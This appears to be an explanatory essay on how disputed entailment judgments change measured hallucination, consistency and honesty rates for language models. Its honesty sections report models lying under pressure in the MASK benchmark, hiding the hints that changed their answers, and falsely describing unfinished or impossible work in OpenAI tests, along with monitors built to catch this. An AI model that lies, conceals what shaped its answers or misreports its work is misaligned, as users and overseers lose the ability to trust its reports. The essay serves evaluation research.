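The order reverses in one of the four benchmark comparisons. With the expert's questions, it reverses in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth becomes a tie. Das and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is less likely than GPT-4 to contradict the evidence, even when its overall hallucination rate is similar.

However, some of these figures can't be right under the study's definitions. Contradicted claims are supposed to be a subset of the hallucinated ones, so the percentages on the right should never exceed those on the left. They do for GPT-4 in six of the eight rows, and across all the systems in the study in 10 of 28 cases.

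*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), the original description of the benchmark by the same three researchers, suggests an explanation. It reports the same hallucination rates per claim as the later study, and it counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the expected answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. A claim that contradicts the expected answer but is supported by a retrieved passage would therefore not count as hallucinated. It would still count as a contradiction if that measure compares claims only with the expected answer.

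The contradiction labels are also unreliable. In the same benchmark paper, a legal expert labeled 453 claims about the GDPR and found seven contradictions. The automated checker found one of the seven, and only about one in 38 of its contradiction labels was correct. It did better on the civil code, finding 8 of 24, but three-quarters of its contradiction labels were still wrong. The reversal with E5 on the GDPR depends on 17 answers from GPT-4 and 8 from GPT-5 that the checker labeled as containing a contradiction. If the checker was equally unreliable there, most of those 25 labels could be wrong.

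GPT-5 may add more unsupported material than GPT-4 while contradicting its sources less, but these data are too weak to establish this. They show, however, that the ranking of the two models depends on the definition of hallucination.

### When the source should be the only authority

Valjakka and colleagues criticize only tests that are meant to measure factual correctness. When a response is supposed to rely only on the source, adding a true claim can still be a fault. On Vectara's leaderboard, for example, a summary that adds a correct fact from outside the article violates the instructions.

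Researchers have long disagreed about how strictly to judge unsupported claims when the instruction doesn't specify. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found no consensus on whether a summary may contain true information that its source lacks. In one example, a model's summary of an article about a London mayoral election correctly adds the year, 2016, which the article doesn't give. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summaries add is true and can provide useful background. Bao and colleagues' "benign" label covers such cases.

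The argument for strict scoring is clearest when someone has to rely on the source itself. A lawyer who cites a regulation needs it to support the answer's claim, and a true statement with the wrong citation is no use in court. The benchmark paper cites an earlier study of commercial legal research tools that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The most common failure was citing a real source that didn't support the answer. A judge that checks only whether the answer is true would miss many of these failures.

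Sources can also be wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that misdates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that correctly answers 1998. The paper counts the answer as a hallucination because the model was supposed to follow the text. Valjakka and colleagues' formula for factual correctness would also flag it, because the formula counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. If the model had repeated 2001, the answer would be faithful to the source, but a judge of factual correctness who knew the real date would flag it. This is the reverse of what happens with true additions, and it can occur only when the reference is inaccurate.

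Source faithfulness is also easier to judge, because the judge needs only the source and doesn't have to know whether the claim is true. A language model that checks facts from memory may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is judging, and it will then mark them as correct.

An evaluation can count true but unsupported claims separately instead of scoring all unsupported claims the same way. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) divide claims that no retrieved passage supports into "self-knowledge", which matches the expected answer, and hallucinations, which don't. They note that a low self-knowledge score is better when a system is supposed to rely only on the retrieved text.

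The legal benchmark uses these measures. With E5 on the GDPR, 14.3% of GPT-5's claims had no support in the retrieved passages. Unsupported claims that nonetheless matched the expected answer made up 8.6% of the total, which left 5.6% as hallucinations. The later study's stricter count, which includes only contradictions, gives 1.5%. A developer could therefore report a hallucination rate of 14.3%, 5.6% or 1.5% for the same answers.

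## How do disputed judgments enter measures of a model's consistency?

Das and colleagues could count GPT-5's errors in several ways because they had an expected answer to compare with. Someone who asks a chatbot a new question usually doesn't have one, but a consistency measure doesn't require it. The evaluator asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model is guessing. This still requires an entailment judgment, about whether two of the model's answers mean the same thing, and people can dispute that too.

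### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this kind. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, refined the measure and used it to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

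The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question, usually ten, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions.
3. Put answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where x is the question, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability the model gives to all the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. If those probabilities aren't available, Farquhar and colleagues use each group's share of the sampled answers, which works about as well.

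Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better describes a model that is fairly sure. Entropy is 0 when every answer is in one group, even if that answer is wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to detect such errors.

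Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. AUROC, the main measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. The right and wrong labels come from comparing answers with references, and people can dispute these labels too. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on one set of trivia answers and 0.75 on a set of ambiguous questions.

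### Ten answers in two wordings

Suppose a model answers "What did Jack Nicklaus win at Augusta in 1963?" ten times, five times with "The Masters" and five times with "A green jacket". If the judge decides that the two answers entail each other, all ten responses form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If not, they form two groups with a share of 0.5 each, and the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

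An evaluator who flags every question with an entropy above 0.6 will therefore flag this one as a likely hallucination in the second case but not in the first. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and none is wrong. The flag depends on a single judgment about what a green jacket means, and VeriGray's annotators were divided on that judgment.

Farquhar and colleagues report that a model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the judge put the answers in separate groups and their method flagged the question as a confabulation. Entropy without grouping didn't flag it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the flag a mistake because the exact day probably didn't matter here, though they say it would in other contexts.

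A disputed equivalence has its largest effect when the model is otherwise consistent, because splitting a group in half raises the entropy by the group's share of the answers times ln 2. If the two Nicklaus wordings make up all ten answers, the split adds 0.69. If they make up only eight, four each, and the other two answers name a different tournament, the split adds 0.55, raising the entropy from 0.50 to 1.05.

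### What the question contributes

A one-word answer entails a full sentence only when it is read with its question, as with "Melbourne" and the River Yarra. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to both answers before the NLI model compares them. This also largely removes the doubt about whether two sentences describe the same event. That doubt caused some of the disagreement in the older datasets.

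The question should also determine how much detail matters. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equally good answers to "In what year did the service launch?" but not to "On what date?" Under strict two-way entailment, they count as different answers to both questions, because the year doesn't imply the date.

Some researchers have loosened the rule. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images, prompts the judge to "Ignore differences in wording or detail level" and compare the core claims. This would group the two BSkyB answers together, but it could also group answers that differ in detail when the question is about the exact date. Because their NLI model missed some real entailments, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers for biographies as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

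### Groups that depend on the order of comparison

Sorting answers into groups assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A judge's decisions don't have to follow this rule. Suppose the ten BSkyB answers are "1 October 1998" (four times), "October 1998" (twice) and "1998" (four times). A judge that tolerates small differences in detail might accept "October 1998" as equivalent to either of the others, but not accept "1 October 1998" as equivalent to "1998".

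To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each group. If "October 1998" comes first, all the other answers match it and the entropy is 0. If either of the others comes first, the answers split six to four and the entropy is 0.67. In a random order, "October 1998" comes first one time in five, so an evaluator using a threshold of 0.6 would flag the same ten answers four times in five.

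Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups can depend on the order of the answers. They say this caused no noticeable problem, because most equivalences looked clear-cut when they inspected the results, but they don't report how often reordering the answers changed a score.

The looser rule for biographies makes this problem more likely. Under that rule, "1998" counts as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although those two dates contradict each other.

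*VISTA* avoids the dependence on order by merging all answers connected by a chain of accepted pairs. *HEDGE* (2025) does much the same, with an added filter for contradictions. The BSkyB answers would then always form one group. But one wrong link can join two large groups. If a model gives five right answers and five identical wrong ones, 25 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each of these pairs, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of accepting at least one. A single such error would reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0, and the evaluator would miss a real inconsistency. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of how varied models' claims are, lets a claim join a group if it matches any one member, then uses a second algorithm to break up large groups.

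### Contradictions between samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes another approach, which has a version based on NLI. It checks each sentence of a response against several other responses to the same prompt, without forming groups. Each of the other responses serves as the source and the sentence as the claim. The score is the average of

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

where z_c and z_e are the NLI model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. A higher average suggests a hallucination.

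The formula leaves out the neutral label, so a high score only means that contradiction is more likely than entailment. This matters when the other responses don't mention the subject of the sentence. Suppose the NLI model gives neutral a probability of 98%, contradiction 1.5% and entailment 0.5%. The formula gives 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75, which looks like strong evidence of a hallucination. If the probabilities of contradiction and entailment were swapped, the score would be 0.25. The result can therefore depend on a small difference between two labels that are both very unlikely according to the NLI model.

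*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a method with the same name but keeps all three labels. The sentence above would score 0.015. The benchmark also uses a different NLI model and gives each response the score of its worst sentence. This version will probably give a low score to an invented detail that no other response mentions. The right score is hard to determine, because a model may also mention a true detail only once.

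### Consistency across paraphrased questions

Evaluators can also reword the question and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) did this with fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC is inconsistent. The test uses relations with only one correct answer per subject, so two different answers contradict each other and no judge has to compare them. People still have to decide whether the two sentences ask for the same thing. The researchers call such sentences "quasi-paraphrases", a looser category than exact paraphrases.

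Measuring consistency across free-text answers requires a judge to decide whether the answers agree. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) compares pairs of answers and tries four ways of deciding this, including entailment and the absence of contradiction. The choice between those two can change the score for disputed pairs. If the ten Nicklaus answers came from ten rewordings of the question, they would form 45 pairs, 20 with the same wording and 25 with different wording. If the judge labels the 25 differently worded pairs neutral, the model is consistent on 20 of 45 pairs (44%) when agreement requires entailment, and on all 45 when it only requires no contradiction. A later study, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), also uses a paraphrase detector and counts two answers as equivalent if the detector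 gives at least a 0.8 probability that they are.

*SaGE* (2024) applies the idea to moral questions. It rewords a question, collects the model's answers, extracts the moral rule behind each one, and compares the rules using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The measure doesn't check separately for contradiction, which could be a weakness because opposite claims often have similar embeddings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys such methods, including SAC3, which compares answers across different models as well as across reworded questions.

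### How well the groups match human judgment

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment step by hand on 300 examples from each of two datasets. The step was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. But when they raised the randomness setting to 1.5, it was right on only 61 of 100 examples, because many of the answers were nonsense. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge for their main tests partly because it agreed well with human raters.

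McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had a person group GPT-4o-mini's answers by meaning for 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". An NLI model's judgments matched the person's on 85% of answer pairs for questions where the person found more than one meaning, and on 89% where the person put all the answers in one group. For a prompted language model, the figures were 84% and 80%.

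Those last two figures are the most useful here because every disagreement on these questions is a split that the person rejected, and each one raises an entropy that should have been 0. A prompted judge would disagree on 20% of pairs if it split off about one answer in nine. The study used only one annotator, so it can't show how many of these splits a second person would have accepted. Kuhn and colleagues' check has the same limitation, since they don't report how often annotators agreed.

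The NLI model did about as well as the prompted model, even though McCabe and colleagues didn't show it the question. Including the question seems to help a little in other tests.

### Replacing the judge or the grouping rule

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have focused too much on how to combine comparisons and too little on the comparisons themselves. In their tests, NLI models gave pairs like "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary embeddings rated pairs in which only the key fact differed as too similar, with an average of 0.91.

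They trained their own model to compare answers and put it into existing detectors, leaving the rest of each method unchanged. AUROC rose in 120 of 126 comparisons. The table shows the results for semantic entropy, averaged over three models for each dataset.

| Dataset | NLI judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
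| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.610 | 0.726 |

In a related detector, removing the question from the new judge's input lowered the average from 0.759 to 0.742.

The gains in the table probably overstate how much a new judge would help elsewhere, because the baseline was unusually low. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with three other small models. Hoche and colleagues' improved AUROC of 0.840 is within that range.

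Their training method also settles many disputes by convention. It treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as the same answer whenever a grader accepts both. This rule is sensible for predicting whether a grader will mark an answer correct, which is also what they test the detectors on. It would work less well for someone who cared about the exact date.

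Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compared two versions of semantic entropy on Gemma-2-9B, one grouping answers by NLI and the other by embeddings. Each version scored higher in five of ten tests, and the largest gap favored embeddings, 0.668 to 0.535.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) also replaces NLI with embeddings and reports competitive AUROCs with limited losses. Its method sorts answers into at least two groups unless their embeddings are virtually identical, so it would split the Nicklaus answers even if everyone agreed that they meant the same thing. The AUROC can still be good because it depends only on how questions rank against one another. If the method wrongly raises entropy by a similar amount for most questions with consistent answers, their ranking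 hardly changes, but a threshold chosen for another version of semantic entropy would no longer work. The researchers also tune two of the method's settings on labeled answers, which the original semantic entropy method doesn't need.

### When errors average out

A common defense of these measures is that individual mistakes matter little because each score combines many comparisons. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) proves a version of this for a method that uses the whole pattern of accepted pairs instead of comparing answers with one member of each group. As the number of texts grows, the estimated entropy approaches the value that correct groups would give. The proof assumes that the judge's errors are random and that the judge accepts equivalent pairs with one probability and other pairs with a lower one.

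Comparing many pairs of answers corrects for a judge's random errors. Suppose five answers say "The Masters" and five say "A green jacket", and the judge accepts the two as equivalent 80% of the time, independently for each pair. It will accept about 20 of the 25 mixed pairs, which is more than enough to group the answers together. But if it consistently treats the two wordings as different, it will reject all 25. With 100 answers split evenly, it will reject all 2,500 mixed pairs, and the entropy will still be ln 2. More samples make the result more stable but don't correct it. Averaging in *SelfCheckGPT* has the same limit, because a phrase that the NLI model misreads in one comparison will probably cause errors in the others.

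Errors can also average out across questions. Farquhar and colleagues found a higher AUROC with semantic entropy than without grouping, so imperfect grouping is better than none for ranking answers. This is weaker evidence that the share of questions an evaluator flags is accurate. Entropy can't fall below 0, so when all of a model's answers mean the same thing, grouping errors can only raise it. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.27 groups for questions the model answered correctly and 1.77 for those it got wrong. One false split adds one group, twice the difference between those averages. On TriviaQA, the averages were 1.89 and 3.89, so a false split adds half the difference.

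McCabe and colleagues found an error in the other direction, where entropy comes out too low because ten samples usually miss some of the less likely meanings. Their correction estimates how many meanings are missing, partly from the number of groups with only one answer. But a disputed wording can also create such groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing and the judge puts two of them each in its own group, there are three groups instead of one. One standard formula that they build on, (groups × answers) / (answers − single-answer groups), then gives 3 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 3.75 meanings.

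Disputed judgments can also distort comparisons between models. If an NLI judge often separates short answers from long ones, as Hoche and colleagues found, a model that varies the length of its answers will seem less consistent than one that always replies in a single word. Adding more questions won't remove that difference.

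## How do disputed judgments enter measures of a model's honesty?

Honesty tests compare what a model tells people with a second text, because a model can give the same answer every time and still be dishonest. In a test of lying, the second text is the answer the model gives when it has no reason to lie. In a test of written reasoning, it is a hint that changed the model's answer. In a test of honest reporting, it is the record of what the model did. A judge then makes an entailment judgment by deciding whether the two texts conflict or whether one discloses what the other contains.

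### Lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a blank to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a one-sided press statement.
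2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact neutrally, usually three times, with two indirect questions added if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. A prompted language model works out how each response fills in the blank, and a program compares the results.

Ren and colleagues chose this design because a judge that compared the two responses directly proved unreliable. But the third step still requires an entailment judgment. Suppose a model believes that the poverty rate was 11.4% and writes in a press statement that "by 2020, poverty in America was all but gone". Many readers will conclude that the rate was below 5%, although the sentence gives no number. The statement counts as a lie if the judge agrees with them, but only as evasion if the judge finds no clear answer in it. Under the judge's instructions,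 "some people say" commits the model to nothing and "all scientific evidence indicates" does commit it, but the sentence about poverty falls between these two examples.

Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time, differing on about 20 examples. They don't report how many of these involved evasion, or how often two people would have agreed. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the automated verdicts in 83.6% of cases, but this check excluded the evasive responses, which are probably the most disputable.

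The line between lying and evasion matters because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same, 73.4% and 72.0%, but Claude was explicitly honest on 47.6% of examples and Llama on only 21.6%. On half of the examples, Llama either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A judge that read more into vague statements could therefore lower Llama's score much more than Claude's. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, had the highest score in the full results, 86.9%, but the lowest share of explicitly honest answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that small models may score well because they lack beliefs to contradict, and they report a second analysis that excludes examples where the model lacked a consistent belief.

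### How hint tests work

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to find signs of misbehavior in it. This works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Hint tests check whether it does by adding an influence that the researchers control.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a large test of this kind. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the case as influenced and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced cases in which it did.

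Such rates have supported broad conclusions about models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues considerably more often than other models. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. In Young's test, the same model's rate was 74.8% with one classifier and 94.8% with another. The choice of classifier accounts for the whole 20-point difference between Young's two figures. The difference from 39% could also reflect Young's more explicit hints or any changes to the model in the meantime.

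### Three classifiers on the same cases

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases. The first searched the reasoning for 38 patterns of words, such as "professor suggests" or "previous conversation", and found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. The second, the "pipeline", used the same patterns but sent the cases they didn't match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case independently and found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

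The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet for each type of hint, with B as the hinted answer. The "only" columns count the cases in which only one of them found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | What the model reads | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
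| Consistency | You chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Hidden tags give B as the answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key shows B | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The gap for sycophancy hints was 43.4 percentage points, and nearly all the disagreements went in the same direction. Kappa is close to zero partly because the pipeline accepted almost everything, but the two classifiers also disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 cases (44%).

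A small gap between the two classifiers' rates can also hide disagreement about individual cases. For grader hints, the rates differ by only 2.9 points, yet the classifiers disagreed on 543 cases, or 19%. Most of these disagreements went in opposite directions, so they canceled out in the rates.

The disagreements also changed the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's responses to grader hints but 24.2% of its responses to sycophancy hints. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there were so few models. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

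### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young traces much of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and presenting it as a reason. In one typical response, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then adds, "after careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B". The word patterns match the reference to the professor, so the pipeline counts an acknowledgement. Sonnet doesn't count one, because the model presents its answer as the result of its own analysis.

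Both decisions are reasonable. Someone who reads the reasoning to find out what might have influenced the model will learn about the professor, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B will be misled, since it had given a different answer before it saw the hint. One reader may also take "I also arrive at B" as polite deference to an expert, while another takes it as a claim of independence.

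Metadata hints caused the reverse problem. A model wrote that D "appears most consistent with the expected format". None of the patterns matched this sentence, but Sonnet treated "expected format" as a reference to the hidden tags. That reading is generous, because the phrase could also describe the form of the question.

### One disputed judgment or two different ones?

Young's classifiers might not disagree. If one measures whether the reasoning mentions a hint and another measures whether it relies on the hint, both can be right, and we would learn nothing about disputed judgments from their results.

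This objection is largely correct for sycophancy hints. The word patterns alone matched 96.8% of the cases, and matched cases never reached the panel, so the panel can have contributed only about ten of the pipeline's acknowledgements. Almost all of the 883 one-sided disagreements must therefore be between the word patterns and a language model that was answering a different question.

The objection works less well for the other hints, because the panel and Sonnet had the same prompt, which Young gives in full. Each judge had to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", and to answer no if the model mentioned the hint but then reasoned independently. Across all five types of hint, the panel answered no in 1,791 cases. Sonnet answered yes in 722 of them, or 40%.

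The panel and Sonnet didn't always read the same text. The panel's copy was cut to 4,000 characters, while Sonnet could see up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. The median reasoning text ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, or about 3,300 to 15,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. The panel therefore often missed the end, where a model is likely to explain its final choice. Some of the 722 disagreements must come from this, but we can't tell how many from the published counts. The cases are also harder than average, because the word patterns had already removed the most obvious acknowledgements.

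Young's results therefore reflect different definitions, different excerpts and probably some real disagreement about what a passage implies. A reader who sees only a published acknowledgement rate can't separate these. The results for the word patterns are also inconsistent. The breakdown by hint type implies an overall rate of about 82%, while the breakdown by model agrees with the reported 74.4%. The estimate of ten cases for sycophancy depends on which breakdown is right, but the comparison between the panel and Sonnet doesn't.

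### What human labels add

Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier comes closest to human judgment or whether people would agree with one another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labeled by hand 100 hint cases in which the model had changed its answer. Their judge, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the human labels on 80 cases. By those labels, however, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. A GPT-4o judge agreed on 87 cases, and 80% of the acknowledgements it reported were real.

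The counts can be reconstructed from the published figures. The human labels contained 16 acknowledgements. The small judge found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 other cases, while GPT-4o found 4 and wrongly flagged 1. A program that always answered "not acknowledged" would have agreed with the human labels on 84 cases, more than the small judge did.

The acknowledgement rate was 16% by the human labels, 14% by the small judge's labels and 5% by GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was more accurate on individual cases but gave a much worse estimate of the rate, because the small judge's false acknowledgements happened to offset most of the ones it missed. These are small numbers, and Zaman and Srivastava don't report whether a second person labeled the cases. Their result shows how far judges can depart from one set of human labels, but not how disputable those labels are.

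People can agree closely about written reasoning when the question is precise. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a model's reasoning, for instance by replacing a 2 with a 7, and had the model continue from there. Annotators decided whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer, openly corrected it or silently ignored it. Two annotators working independently agreed on 97.4% of 500 cases (kappa = 0.93). In all 13 disagreements, the model hadn't followed the error.

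Automated judges had much more trouble with the same distinction. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge prompt on 15,336 continuations in which the model hadn't followed the error, and the share labeled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four. Their main judge matched the agreed human label on only 76.0% of the cases that people checked, mostly because it reported open corrections where both annotators saw none.

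This is a caution about Young's results, since large differences between judges or between prompts don't prove that people would disagree. But Jia and Mu's annotators had the fairly concrete task of looking for an explicit correction. Deciding whether a model presented a professor's opinion as a reason requires more interpretation, so people could well agree less often.

Other studies suggest that agreement depends on what people have to judge:

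- In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), people judged only whether a model's final answer fit its reasoning. The study describes their agreement as strong. The majority found 70.8% of the examples consistent, compared with 65.3% for the automated judge.
- In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), four people checked 100 reasoning texts from models that control robots. An automated judge matched their majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on which of five links in the reasoning it was checking. But kappa was as low as 0.385, and for one link the average kappa between two people was only 0.526.
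- In *SpatialChain* (2026), people rated how faithful a model's reasoning about an image was on a continuous scale. The rank correlation between human raters was just 0.443, slightly below the 0.488 between the automated judge and an individual rater.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) had annotators judge whether written reasoning truthfully reflects the model's internal process, which is an even harder question. They couldn't observe that process and had to infer it from gaps and contradictions in the text. Their instructions sensibly included a third label, "uncertain". Acknowledgement rates depend on judging whether reasoning acknowledges a hint, and none of these studies measured how often people agree on that judgment.

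### When silence counts against a model

A hint test counts a model's reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changed the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Written reasoning is a short summary of an enormous computation, so it has to leave out most of what influenced the answer.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would acknowledge the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the chance for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra responses made little difference. They infer that many of the responses that left out the professor's hint were incomplete, since the model could acknowledge the hint but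 often didn't.

That inference is debatable. If a model acknowledges a hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that almost always leaves the hint out. In practice, someone monitoring a model usually reads one response, so it helps little that another might have acknowledged the hint. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out differs from denying it, and an acknowledgement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

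Whether a model counts as silent about a hint also depends on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in models' reasoning and in their final answers. It found them in 87.8% of the reasoning texts and 32.8% of the answers. Young reports a similar gap and concludes that models suppress in their answers what they recognize in their reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% in the reasoning and 0.0% in the answers.

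At least part of that gap has a simpler explanation. Young's instructions told every model to think through the problem and then give its final answer "as a single letter". A model that follows them exactly cannot mention a professor in that answer. Leaving the professor out would be a fault if the user expected an explanation, but here the user had asked for a letter.

### Reports of completed work

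In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". A judge therefore has to compare the response with the model's private reasoning as well as with a log of its actions. For example, the judge has to decide whether "this should work" in the reasoning conflicts with "this works" in the response.

OpenAI gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete and counted deceptive responses. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor, o3:

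| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle that can't be removed | 17% | 47% |
| Question that needs a broken browsing tool | 11% | 61% |
| Question about a chart, with the image missing | 9% | 87% |

The missing-image test should be the easiest to judge, because a model that describes a chart it never received has clearly invented something. The coding test leaves more room for interpretation, because an agent may have done some of the work and described it loosely. Still, disputed judgments are unlikely to account for differences this large.

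OpenAI also used an automated monitor to look for deception in the models' reasoning during conversations typical of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 81% figure depends on how common deception was in that set, which OpenAI doesn't report. If deception is rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of the flags there will be wrong. OpenAI also doesn't report how people decided which examples were deceptive, or how often they agreed.

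### Misleading without saying anything false

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests.

An omission is harder to judge than a false statement because there is no sentence to check. Let L be the log of what the model did and M its message to the user. As before, ⊨ means "implies".

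- M contains a false statement if, for some claim c in M, L ⊨ ¬c.
- M omits a fact f if L ⊨ f but M ⊭ f.

The second condition is far too broad by itself, because a log may contain thousands of facts and any readable message omits nearly all of them. The judge needs a further condition, either that a reader of M would conclude that f is false, or that the reader would want to know f. Deciding what a reader would conclude is an entailment judgment about something the message never states. It depends on implicature, which people already disagree about when they judge single sentences. Deciding what the reader would want to know depends on the user's needs, which the judge has to guess.

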